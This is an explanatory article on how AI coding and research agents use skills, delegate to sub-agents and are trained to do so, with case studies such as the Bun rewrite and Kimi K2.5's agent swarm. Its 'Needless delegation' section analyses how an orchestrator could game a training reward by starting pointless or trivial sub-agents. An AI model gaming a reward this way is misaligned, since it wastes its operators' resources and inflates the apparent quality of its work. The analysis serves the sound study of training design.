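Lin and colleagues then added limits to each skill, such as when it applies, what warning signs to look for and what to avoid. The margin fell to 2.26. Replacing the limits with an equal length of extra procedural text lowered the margin to 5.14, about two-thirds of the reduction the limits produced. The content of the limits seems to help, but the margin is also sensitive to other changes in the prompt.

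In some cases, the benefits of skills still outweighed the trap. On AppWorld, which tests multi-step tasks in simulated apps, skills from successes alone helped all four Qwen models tested, raising the 14-billion-parameter model's score, for example, from 33.3% to 46.4%. On BFCL, a test of function calling that includes cases where the obvious tool is missing, the same kind of skills lowered the two smaller models' scores by up to 2.5 points and raised the two larger models' scores by up to 3.3.

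### What a good skill does for an agent

*Demystifying Agent Skills* helps explain how the same kind of document can cause both gains and losses. Jiang and colleagues turned records of agents' earlier runs into either cleaned-up accounts of what happened or skills. They then compared how agents did on the same tasks when given the accounts, the skills, or neither. Agents given skills beat those given accounts by an average of 6.06 percentage points.

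They also labelled a sample of 240 runs by how the agent had used its material. In 65.7% of the skill cases, the skill was what they call a procedural anchor, keeping the agent to a reliable order of setup, tool calls and checks. Agents with skills made fewer mistakes such as setting up the environment wrongly or producing the wrong output format. The cleaned-up accounts also contained useful steps, but they included dead ends and abandoned attempts.

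Skills supplied knowledge the agent lacked in only 4.5% of the skill cases. That figure probably wouldn't hold for human-written skills such as the flood-frequency method in SkillsBench. A skill distilled from an agent's own runs can contain little beyond what the agent already knew or discovered during those runs.

Jiang and colleagues tested Codex and Gemini CLI on three benchmarks each, using skills made from earlier runs. In all six combinations, the agents did better with skills made from five successful runs than with no skill, and worse with skills made from five failed runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Codex scored 59.4% with no skill, 75.5% with skills from successes and 51.6% with skills from failures.

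This is consistent with the imitation trap, because these agents were repeating the tasks their skills came from, so the old method still applied. A skill from past successes becomes risky when a new task only looks like the old one. The agent in Dong and colleagues' document example had this problem on a small scale, because it stuck to a procedure that didn't cover everything the task required.

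### Whether to push agents to use skills more

As a simple response to underuse, Liu and colleagues instructed agents on their ten-task subset to consider skills before starting work. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the share of relevant skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 44.6%, and the share of runs in which they opened none fell from 62.2% to 15.7%. Agents still didn't always follow through. On a cruise-control task, GLM-5 planned to load three skills but opened only one and failed the task.

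Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks agents solved with this instruction, or how many wrong skills they opened, so it isn't clear whether opening more skills helped. That would depend on which skills they were. Suppose opening a useful skill raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and opening a bad one lowers it by 10. If 80% of the newly opened skills are useful, the average gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points. If only 30% are useful, the average is a loss of 1 point.

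Between 76% and 89% of the skills that the three open-weight models opened from the largest library were relevant. Agents could therefore use skills more, although the relevance of the ones they now ignore may be harder to judge. Even human-reviewed skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks in the first version of SkillsBench, so an agent told to use every relevant skill would do worse on some tasks that it could have done by itself.

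Blunt instructions would probably reduce underuse somewhat but increase misuse. A shortlist seems to avoid some of that misuse. It more than doubled the share of relevant skills that agents opened from the largest library, and 79% to 91% of the skills they opened were relevant, about the same as without the shortlist.

A shortlist can't fix a relevant skill that contains a misleading example or an excessive checklist. Dong and colleagues recommend that skill authors separate what a task requires from examples, defaults and optional steps. Adding limits to skills may help, but the evidence is mixed. On AppWorld, the smallest Qwen model scored 29.8% without skills and 29.2% with skills that included limits. It reached 36.3% only when the software also gave it advice on how to recover after a failed action.

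## When coding and research agents hand work to sub-agents

When an agent loads a skill, it adds the text to what it already knows about the task. A sub-agent starts with almost none of that knowledge, so the orchestrator has to explain any work it hands over.

### One delegation from start to finish

In October 2025, Simon Willison asked Claude Code to document the data that each web page template receives in Datasette, his open-source tool for exploring databases. He added "Use sub-agents" to the request. *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the log.

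Claude first searched the code on its own, then sorted the templates into five groups and started a sub-agent for each group at the same time. The sub-agents made 84 tool calls and used about 422,000 tokens. The slowest took just under two minutes, whereas running all five in sequence would have taken more than eight. Claude produced a single document, which Willison found very comprehensive. He doesn't describe a run without sub-agents, which might have produced the same document more slowly but with fewer tokens.

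In June 2025, Willison recorded Claude Code's traffic and captured its instructions for writing task messages. They told Claude to write a highly detailed message and specify exactly what the sub-agent should return, because neither side could send a follow-up. Claude was to delegate open-ended searches for a word such as "config", but look up a known file or a named class directly. It was also told to generally trust the sub-agent's results.

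In the current version of Claude Code, the Explore sub-agent can read files but not change them. It starts without the project's instruction file or the usual snapshot of which files have changed. With some types of account, Anthropic runs Explore on Opus even when the main conversation uses Fable, so one model may search the code while another acts on the findings.

*Brief a subagent like a stranger*, part of a practitioner's guide to Claude Code, warns that a terse order such as "Fix the auth bug" leads to shallow, generic work. The sub-agent doesn't know what the orchestrator has tried or ruled out, or what the user cares about. Suppose the user says that login fails only for old accounts, and the orchestrator has ruled out the cookie code. If the task message omits this, the sub-agent may spend its whole run on the cookie code and report a suspicious line there. An orchestrator that trusts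 the report will then change working code.

Details also get lost when sub-agents report back. A sub-agent that runs the tests might report only that three failed, which is accurate but little help in fixing them. *Clarify sub-agent delegation guidance*, a change to the prompt of the code editor Zed, instructs the orchestrator to ask for the relevant failing lines. It also discourages the orchestrator from repeating work it has delegated.

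Newer models can repair a poor task message during the run. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends using long-lived sub-agents that keep their context between subtasks, and telling the orchestrator to intervene when a sub-agent goes off track or lacks information. The orchestrator can also keep working while sub-agents run. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that this shortened coding tasks on average, at similar quality and cost, but that the model "still often chooses to wait".

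When developers turn off Opus 5's thinking, the model sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the software doesn't run it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* notes that the turn still ends normally and that the stray text stays in the conversation, where it affects later turns. A request for a sub-agent is also a tool call, so it could fail in the same way, and the sub-agent would never start. This resembles the Power Plant loop in Pokémon, where Gemini kept requesting a tool that the harness never ran.

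### Anthropic's research system in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic described how it built the research feature of its Claude app, in an article that Willison quotes. A lead agent planned the research and started sub-agents that searched in parallel and condensed what they found. The lead agent also saved its plan to memory, because the system cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among its sub-agents and found them, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

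Early versions of Anthropic's research system delegated far too much, starting 50 sub-agents for simple queries. They also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and their agents distracted one another with updates. Anthropic dealt with these errors mainly by changing the prompts. The lead agent had to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In a prompt it published, Anthropic also told the lead agent to start several sub-agents at once, typically three, unless the query was straightforward.

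Some of the later restraint therefore came from the prompt, where Anthropic had written its own judgement about how many sub-agents to use. The problem was at least partly one of elicitation, since the same models could run a sensible search once they had rules to follow. But following those rules doesn't show that Opus 4 could have worked out the right number itself.

Anthropic also had an agent improve tool descriptions. The agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the description so that other agents would avoid the mistakes it had made. Agents with the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A model can therefore improve the description that other agents use to decide when and how to call a tool, if it can test the tool first.

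### Separating the extra agents from the extra tokens

The research system used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent. These are averages over general use and may not match token use on the research test, but the two systems in the 90.2% comparison very probably did not have equal token budgets.

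A larger budget can explain a lot by itself. When Sesterhenn and colleagues gave TroVE's baseline as many tries as TroVE, its score doubled and nearly all of TroVE's advantage disappeared. Suppose that a single research agent answers 40% of questions correctly. A 90.2% improvement would raise this to about 76%. But if the single agent made four independent attempts at each question and could always recognise a correct answer, it would reach

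1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ ≈ 87%

The calculation overstates how well a single agent would do, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions and can't always tell which of its answers is right. A single agent might also fail the board member search on every attempt if the material doesn't fit in one context window. At an equal budget, delegation should have its clearest advantage when a task divides into independent parts that are together too long for one agent to read.

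More recently, Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a gain of 2.8% for Opus 4.6 with sub-agents over its best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. This figure isn't comparable with the 90.2%, because the test and the models are different. However, one reason to delegate has become weaker since 2025. Opus 5 has a context window of a million tokens, five times the limit in the original research system, so a single agent can read much more before it has to discard anything. A gain of 2.8% would rarely justify using four times as many tokens, though it might justify a few more.

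Sub-agents sometimes use extra tokens without improving the result. Anthropic advises developers moving to Opus 5 to remove instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", because the model already checks its own work. Removing such instructions saved tokens with no loss in quality. This evidence is limited to verification and doesn't cover sub-agents that do part of the main task.

Delegation could also lower the score when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a task has ten handovers, and each has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next sub-agent needs. The chance that nothing important gets lost is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even if every sub-agent does its own part perfectly. A single agent has no handovers, although it may forget things as its context fills.

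A fair comparison would give the same model the same total number of tokens with and without sub-agents, on tasks that divide easily and on tasks that don't. Neither of Anthropic's percentages alone is enough to predict the result.

### How readily successive Claude models delegate

In 2026, Anthropic's models went from delegating a lot to delegating less, then back to delegating more. Anthropic describes these tendencies in *Prompting best practices*, its general guide for developers, and in separate guides to each model. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) covers the shift to less delegation, and *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* repeats much of that guide's advice.

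| Model | Tendency, according to Anthropic | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Starts sub-agents even where a simple text search would be faster | Explain when not to delegate |
| Opus 4.7 | Starts fewer than Opus 4.6 | Ask for sub-agents when work spans several files or items |
| Opus 4.8 | Tends to start few | The same as for Opus 4.7 |
| Fable 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models | Use sub-agents frequently |
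| Opus 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models | Reserve them for large, independent tasks and cap their number |

A user of Cursor, another AI code editor, reported the first change in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 Not Utilizing SubAgent Optimally?*. With Opus 4.6, the user often got from planning to execution within 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 tried to handle everything itself unless told to use sub-agents, and planning alone filled 70% of a 300,000-token window. The user went back to Opus 4.6. A reply attributed the difference to the models' defaults, not a Cursor setting. This is one person's experience, but it matches what Anthropic says about the two models.

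The reversal looks more like a change in trained habits than a limit on what the models could do. Opus 4.7 was a stronger model overall than Opus 4.6, so it is unlikely to have lost the ability to delegate. Anthropic also says that a short instruction can get Claude to use sub-agents again. Its two-sentence example rules out sub-agents for work that Claude can complete in a single response and calls for several at once when Claude has many files to read.

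Opus 4.7 also made fewer tool calls of every kind and reasoned more. Starting a sub-agent is a tool call, so the drop in delegation may have been a side effect of this broader change. Anthropic recommends raising the effort setting as one way to get more tool use from Opus 4.8. If that also increases delegation, developers might be able to get more sub-agents without mentioning them.

Old prompts may also explain some of the overuse in Opus 4.6. Developers had written forceful instructions because earlier models used their tools and skills too little. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 responded more strongly to the system prompt, so the same instructions could make them use tools too much. Anthropic recommends replacing wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

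The harness also changed. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports cutting over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Claude Code gives Opus 5 an extra instruction about delegation, but only if the developer uses Claude Code's standard system prompt. The same model may therefore delegate at different rates in two products, even if neither developer has tried to change how often it delegates.

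Users can also make delegation a habit. To save expensive Fable tokens, Willison (2026) told Claude Code in July 2026 to run all coding tasks in sub-agents, using whichever cheaper model it judged suitable. Claude saved this instruction in a memory file for the project. If later sessions follow it, the frequent delegation in their logs will reflect Willison's budget more than Claude's judgment of what each task needs.

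Habit can't account for all of the increase in delegation, because Anthropic also reports better coordination, and a model might reasonably delegate more if it has become better at it. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as much more dependable at starting and managing parallel sub-agents, and says that Opus 5's sub-agents seldom overwrite one another's work.

How often a model delegates also doesn't measure its judgement. Suppose three models are given the same 100 tasks, 30 of which would benefit from a sub-agent.

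| Model | Useful delegations | Unhelpful delegations | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 | 2 | 86 |
| Eager | 28 | 22 | 76 |
| Discerning | 28 | 4 | 94 |

The eager model misses only two opportunities to delegate but makes the most mistakes. The eager and discerning models both delegate more than the cautious one, but only the discerning model has better judgement. A developer who sees only the total number of sub-agents would miss this difference.

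Anthropic's guides describe the tendencies but give no counts like these. To collect them on real work, researchers would need a sample of ordinary sessions, including those in which the model didn't delegate. They would then have to rerun some of the tasks several times each with the opposite choice to find out which choice was better.

Anthropic's advice also differs between models. For Fable 5, Anthropic says that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to work better than self-criticism. For Opus 5, it provides a sample instruction that forbids the model from using sub-agents to check its own work. Both could be right, since the first recommendation is for long runs, where an early mistake can affect days of work. But a developer who moves a prompt from one model to the other could easily end up with too much checking or too little.

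A model that delegates often may still neglect other tools. Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5 a tool called send_to_user, which shows the user an exact message while the agent keeps working. Fable 5 rarely calls it without an instruction in the system prompt, even though the tool's description explains its purpose. Anthropic again recommends adding a sentence about when to use it.

There is less evidence about the other developers' models. OpenAI's two sample instructions for GPT-5.6 suggest that the company also treats the amount of delegation as adjustable. Wotherspoon and Patel say that Gemini CLI sends work to a sub-agent when it judges this to be the most efficient option. One of its built-in sub-agents is essentially a copy of the main agent, intended for jobs with many steps or a lot of output. Wotherspoon and Patel warn that parallel sub-agents use up a customer's allowance faster,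 but they don't say whether Gemini tends to delegate too much or too little.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026, he used Claude to translate it into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors Bun had. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model, a pre-release version of Fable 5.

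The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year for the translation. He ran about 50 "dynamic workflows" with Claude over 11 days. Each was a loop that took a task from a list, gave it to one Claude session, sent the result to at least two others for review, and applied their corrections.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. He then had Claude work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which Rust code has to make explicit and Zig code doesn't. One session proposed an answer, two reviewers looked for faults in it, and the results went into a table for other sessions to consult.

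These two documents gave every sub-agent the same guide, so the orchestrator didn't have to explain every decision again in each task message. Sumner also read the documents, and he tried the process on three files before starting on the rest.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The sessions shared one copy of the code, and one session ran git stash, a command that sets aside unsaved changes. Another restored the changes, and then one ran a command that discards them. Sumner didn't have enough disk space to give every session its own copy. He asked Claude to change the workflow so that no session could use these commands or any slow ones.

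That worked, but too slowly, so Sumner divided the job among four copies of the code, each with 16 Claude sessions, so that 64 could work at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of the code compiled at that point, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Later workflows got Bun's commands working and then its tests passing.

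The reviewers saw only the changes to the code and were told to assume the changes were wrong. In one case, the Rust code called a library to close a communication channel, which the library does after a slight delay. But the code freed the channel's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The code had compiled cleanly, but a reviewer spotted the fault, and the fix kept the memory until the library had finished with it.

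Sumner and Claude divided the work as follows.

| Stage | What Sumner decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | To translate everything at once and keep Bun's structure | Wrote the porting guide and the table of memory lifetimes |
| Trial | To test three files, each with one writer, two reviewers and one fixer | Translated, reviewed and corrected them |
| Translation | To split the work four ways and ban commands that caused conflicts | Changed the workflow as asked and translated the remaining files |
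| Repair | To fix compiler errors, then commands, then tests | Found and made the corrections |

Claude organised many details within this plan, but the loops largely determined when a sub-agent would start and what role it would have. If each of the 1,448 files had the same four roles as in the trial, the first translation alone involved 5,792 assignments. A log of these would make Claude look extremely willing to delegate, although they came mostly from a loop that Sumner had specified. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring the output, and when he found a problem he told Claude how to change the loop.

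The task suited this approach unusually well. The average file had about 370 lines, and the original code showed what each translation should do. Bun's tests, which contained about a million assertions, were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. Many software projects have no such reference, so a sub-agent's mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

*Building an internal agent*, an engineer's series about a company's in-house agent, describes a similar benefit on a smaller scale. The engineer found that sub-agents weren't particularly important to the company's existing workflows, but became extremely useful once ordinary code controlled the work and called a model only for specific decisions. As with Sumner's loops, the model has to do the delegated work well but doesn't have to notice when delegation would help.

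Claude might have designed a similar process if Sumner had given it only the goal. He didn't try this, and he gives "Rewrite Bun in Rust. Don't make any mistakes." as an example of how not to do it.

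## Training models to delegate and to reuse their tools

In the Bun rewrite, Sumner specified loops that largely determined when Claude would start a sub-agent. Developers can also try to train a model to make that decision itself, either by rewarding it for successful runs or by having it imitate a better agent. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has rewarded a model for delegating well and reports better and faster searches. Training a model to reuse the tools it writes is harder, because a tool may become useful thousands of steps after the model wrote it.

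### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes a model that can create sub-agents and give each one a task while it works. Kimi's launch announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents, with no predefined roles, and 1,500 coordinated steps.

The Kimi Team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices in its higher-scoring attempts more likely. The training updated only the orchestrator. Its sub-agents ran on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training, and the orchestrator received their reports like any other tool result. To save computing power, the team started with small sub-agents and switched to larger ones later.

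Keeping the sub-agents fixed makes the final score easier to interpret. The final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs well, so training the whole team on that score would often reward mistakes and punish good work. But fixed sub-agents can't learn to write reports that suit this orchestrator.

A common problem in this kind of training is serial collapse, where the orchestrator reverts to doing everything itself, one step after another. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks alone, 40% with clumsy delegation and 65% with skilled delegation. At first it can only delegate clumsily, so training teaches it to avoid sub-agents before it has practiced enough to benefit from them.

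To prevent this, the Kimi Team added two bonuses to the reward:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf scores the outcome of the task. r_parallel is a bonus for starting sub-agents, and r_finish depends on how many of them complete their assigned work. λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the bonuses. The team gradually lowered both to zero, so by the end of training only the outcome counted.

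The team also wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts didn't include instructions to work in parallel.

On searches that require collecting many items, the swarm raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, so a swarm can't score well just by returning more items.

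The single agent was very probably K2.5 itself, which scores 72.7% on the WideSearch benchmark in the report's main results. If so, the comparison shows what sub-agents add to the trained model. To measure what the training added, the team would need to give the same tools to a version of K2.5 without the delegation training. The swarm was faster, but not necessarily cheaper to run.

Karten and colleagues saw Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, build a tool for itself in Prime Agent but not in Moonshot's own harness. Their experiment didn't test whether K3 delegates better than K2.5.

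### Needless delegation

A bonus for starting sub-agents also rewards an orchestrator for starting many of them without meaningfully dividing the task, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism. The r_finish bonus is meant to prevent this, since a sub-agent is less likely to finish an impossible or meaningless job. But an orchestrator could still earn that bonus by assigning trivial jobs, such as confirming that a file exists.

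Lowering the bonuses to zero removes the incentive, but the orchestrator could keep using unnecessary sub-agents. If ten pointless sub-agents don't change the answer, a reward based only on the answer doesn't penalize their use.

The Kimi Team also limited the time a run could take, which it measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σ over stages (steps by the orchestrator + steps by the slowest sub-agent)

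Suppose an orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, and one more step to combine their answers. The run has 1 + 40 + 1 = 42 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps, the run has only 23. The limit therefore encourages an even division of labour. But adding a fourth sub-agent that takes 15 useless steps leaves the count at 23, while the total number of steps rises from 64 to 79.

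K2.5's training also rewarded saving tokens, which could discourage this waste if the reward counted the sub-agents' tokens as well as the orchestrator's. But the Kimi Team found that models trained under rigid token budgets kept their reasoning short even when they later had more tokens available. It then alternated between training with and without a budget. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, this cut output by 25–30% with little effect on performance. A fixed penalty for each sub-agent might similarly train a model to avoid sub-agents on tasks that need them.

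If nearly every training task suits parallel work, a model can do well by always delegating and never learn to recognise the exceptions. It also needs practice on tasks where a single agent would do better, with a noticeably higher reward for not delegating them.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model works on a long input from inside a code environment and can call itself on parts of that input. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed the idea in 2025. Suppose the input is 5,000 customer complaints, and the question is which product causes the most injuries. The model can leave the complaints in a file, use code to find those that mention an injury, and divide them into batches. It can then call itself separately to judge each batch and add up the answers in code.

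In Prime Agent, the model makes such a call with the rlm command, which starts a sub-agent with its own context window, code environment and history. The parent can keep working until the result arrives as a message. The harness has no rule for when to use rlm, so the model has to choose between writing code, calling a tool and delegating.

Karten and colleagues compared three models in Prime Agent and in other harnesses. On OOLONG, a test of combining information from across a long text, GLM-5.2 scored 0.42 in a harness called Pi and 0.70 in Prime Agent. The other two models' scores differed much less between harnesses. Opus 5 scored 0.92 in Claude Code and 0.90 in Prime Agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.90 in Codex and 0.94 in Prime Agent.

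GLM may not be better at using recursive calls, though. Claude Code and Codex were built by the developers of the models that ran in them, but Pi wasn't built by GLM's developer, which may have lowered GLM's scores. The scores also don't measure how often each model called itself, and a model can answer some of these questions with code alone.

In one long run, Sonnet 5 played Factorio for seven days. The main agent started 633 sub-agents in 149 waves, an average of about four per wave, and never had more than seven active at once. The sub-agents worked on specialised tasks in parallel and didn't build up deeper layers of sub-agents. The agents researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies and were still making progress when the run ended. Without a matching run by a single agent, it's hard to tell how many of the 633 were worth starting.

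The model-training experiment with Kimi K3 suggests that familiarity with a harness affects how a model uses it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same task and could test ideas in separate code before launching a full training run. Per training run, it did this about six times as often in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Karten and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's own harness has a similar way of running code, so the model had probably practised this during training. That is a guess about DeepSeek's training, but it would explain the difference.

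Karten and colleagues expect that training models together with their harnesses will become the main source of new abilities on long tasks. They suggest training separately on recursive calls and on the parts of Continual Harness, such as skills and memory, to see what each contributes. They trained no models in Prime Agent, so its results can't show whether such training would work.

### Gemma-4 learns the format before the game

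In the earlier Continual Harness project, Karten and colleagues did train models inside the harness. They first trained Gemma-4, Google's family of open models, to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's Pokémon play. The table shows the two larger Gemma-4 models' scores on Emerald, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after this imitation training.

| Measure | 26B before | 26B after | 31B before | 31B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
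| Correct tool format | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Usable action | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Relevant action | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The 26-billion-parameter model learned to format its tool calls almost perfectly, but it also hallucinated far more. The 31-billion-parameter model gave fewer usable and relevant actions than before. These results may come from small samples, since a similar test on Red used only 20 moments of play. If the Emerald test also used 20, a score of 0.95 means 19 were correct.

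Neither imitation training nor the offline reinforcement learning that followed produced meaningful progress in the game. Without any imitation training, two Qwen3.5 models could already write tool calls that the harness could parse, but they never left the starting area, so formatting wasn't the only obstacle.

Progress began with online training, which Karten and colleagues ran on Red. In each round, Gemma played 256 steps while the Refiner edited the harness. A Gemini Flash model scored the play, with weights of 0.4 for progress, 0.3 for correct actions, 0.2 for reasoning and 0.1 for format. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote better responses for the low-scoring stretches, and Gemma trained on those responses. The next round continued from the same point in the game.

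Five runs advanced through the game's milestones, some starting from the beginning and others from later saved positions. An untrained Gemma never got past its first milestone. The gains came in bursts, often after several rounds of higher scores. But Karten and colleagues plot only the runs that advanced, so their graph doesn't show how often the method works. Each round also gave Gemma more time to play. A useful control would be to let the imitation-trained Gemma play for just as long in the same harness, without further training.

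The appendix is also inconsistent about whether they started with the 31B or the 26B version of the model. The 31B version is more likely, because they found the 26B model trained on Red unusable in testing.

Even if the training caused all of the progress, it may not have taught Gemma to reuse its tools. Gemma may have advanced mainly by getting better at choosing which buttons to press. The scoring had no separate term for calling a saved skill, and the results don't include a reuse rate.

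### Absorbing a harness into the model

Imitating a stronger model can fail even when the examples are good. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to gain the benefits of a specialised harness without using one. The tasks were editing spreadsheets, using the simulated apps in AppWorld, and working out which chemicals could react to make a given product.

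An AI model first improved a harness for each kind of task. Qwen then attempted training tasks in a minimal harness with only a command line. Before each of Qwen's responses took effect, GPT-5.6 Sol checked it against guidance taken from the improved harness for that kind of task, and either approved it or replaced it with one that Qwen could carry out from the command line. Qwen then trained on the corrected runs.

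| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, Claude Code | 31.0% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 15.9% |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained separately for each kind of task, minimal harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Trained on all three together, minimal harness | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

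With separate training, Qwen slightly outperformed the untrained model running in its specialised harness and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens. Chemistry was the exception, because the chemistry harness also supplied chemical knowledge and software for checking answers. Claude Code made the untrained model perform worse, much as the richer harness did with Flash-Lite in Pokémon.

Ye and colleagues also tested other sources of training examples on the chemistry tasks.

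| Source of examples | Success of the source | Success of Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Qwen, corrected without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Qwen, corrected by a reviewer who knew the answer | 98.6% | 15% |
| Qwen, corrected with the harness's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

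Copying GPT-5.6 Sol directly didn't help, and copying it in the specialised harness made Qwen try to use tools it no longer had. There were 100 test tasks, so the difference between 12% and 15% could easily be chance, but the rise to 30% is much less likely to be. Ye and colleagues suggest that a strong model's runs rarely contain the mistakes a weaker model will make, so the weaker model doesn't learn how to recover from them. This may also be why Gemma improved only after its teacher started correcting Gemma's own play.

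They then tested whether the trained model kept 28 habits that Qwen had shown only with the specialised harness. On average, it kept them in 82.3% of the relevant tasks. It validated its chemistry answers with software in all 60 relevant tasks, but retrieved every page of results in only 21 of 53 app tasks. A trained model doesn't have to find and open a file to use a habit, but it can still fail to apply the habit. The test covered only tasks in which the harness had produced the habit, so it doesn't show whether the trained model runs unnecessary checks in other tasks.

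The test tasks were new, but they were the same three kinds that Qwen had trained on. Ye and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of coding agents, in which changing the harness affected performance more than changing the training method did, and practice across several harnesses didn't improve results in an unfamiliar minimal one. Training can also reduce tool use. Ye and colleagues describe EvoHarness-RL, in which training in the simulated household ALFWorld led an agent to make fewer, more selective calls to its harness.

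### Learning to improve a harness for an unfamiliar task

The best evidence of transfer to new kinds of tasks comes from training a model to edit harnesses. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the proposer, to revise the harness of another, the solver. The proposer reads the task description, the current code and a report of how that code performed, then writes a change. Its reward depends mainly on how well the solver does on separate questions with the new harness. The solver's weights stay fixed throughout.

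Training the proposer raised the average score after one revision from 0.32 to 0.62 on 21 families of reasoning puzzles that it hadn't trained on. Before training, its revisions made the harness worse on average. The trained proposer had 4 billion parameters, but it also beat the 35-billion-parameter model whose revisions it had first learned from (average score 0.56).

Much of this may come from one widely useful idea. The proposer's most common revision let the solver write and run code, which helps with many kinds of puzzles. The revisions were more varied in a separate experiment on question answering. A proposer trained on one benchmark improved harnesses for two others, for example by passing the original documents to the solver instead of only summaries. On one of those two, MuSiQue, the share of exactly correct answers averaged 15% after one revision and 27% after ten rounds.

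The proposer has learned a method for improving a harness that also works on tasks beyond the three familiar ones. But it still needs feedback from each new task, including graded practice questions, so it couldn't use this method on a job where no one can grade its early attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also found that useful tools were harder to get than runnable ones. When they told the proposer to build helper tools, it sometimes made them available to the solver, but a helper contributed to the answer in only a minority of those harnesses. Many of the failed harnesses contained a correct algorithm but misread the question, passed the wrong information to the tool or failed to extract its answer. Extra rewards for combining tools didn't produce consistent gains.

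### Credit for a tool that pays off later

Reinforcement learning needs a way to assign credit for a good result to the choices that led to it. In K2.5's training, the basic signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of several attempts at the same task. If two of four attempts succeed, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same value applies to all of the orchestrator's output in that attempt, so creating a pointless sub-agent gets as much credit as creating the one that found the answer. Over thousands of tasks, useful choices should get more credit overall because they appear more often in successful attempts.

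This is harder for a tool that the agent saves and uses much later. Gemma trained after every 256 steps, while the Gemini runs in Yellow Legacy lasted more than 170,000 turns. If Gemma writes a route finder in one round and it helps ten rounds later, it raises the later round's score, when the training step that included writing it is already over. The score of the earlier round may even have been lower, because Gemma was writing code instead of moving through the game.

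Longer training windows would help, but many reinforcement learning methods give distant rewards less weight. With a common discount of 0.999 per step, a reward 256 steps away keeps 77% of its value, while one 5,000 steps away keeps only 0.7%. Removing the discount lets the later reward count fully but also adds noise from thousands of unrelated choices.

Suppose a saved skill cuts 200 button presses from a run, and the total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1,000. With n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between runs with the skill and runs without it is

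1,000 × √(2/n)

Bringing this down to 100, half the size of the effect, would take 200 runs in each group. A day of Gemini Pro in Continual Harness costs about $130, so the 400 runs needed to evaluate one skill would cost about $52,000.

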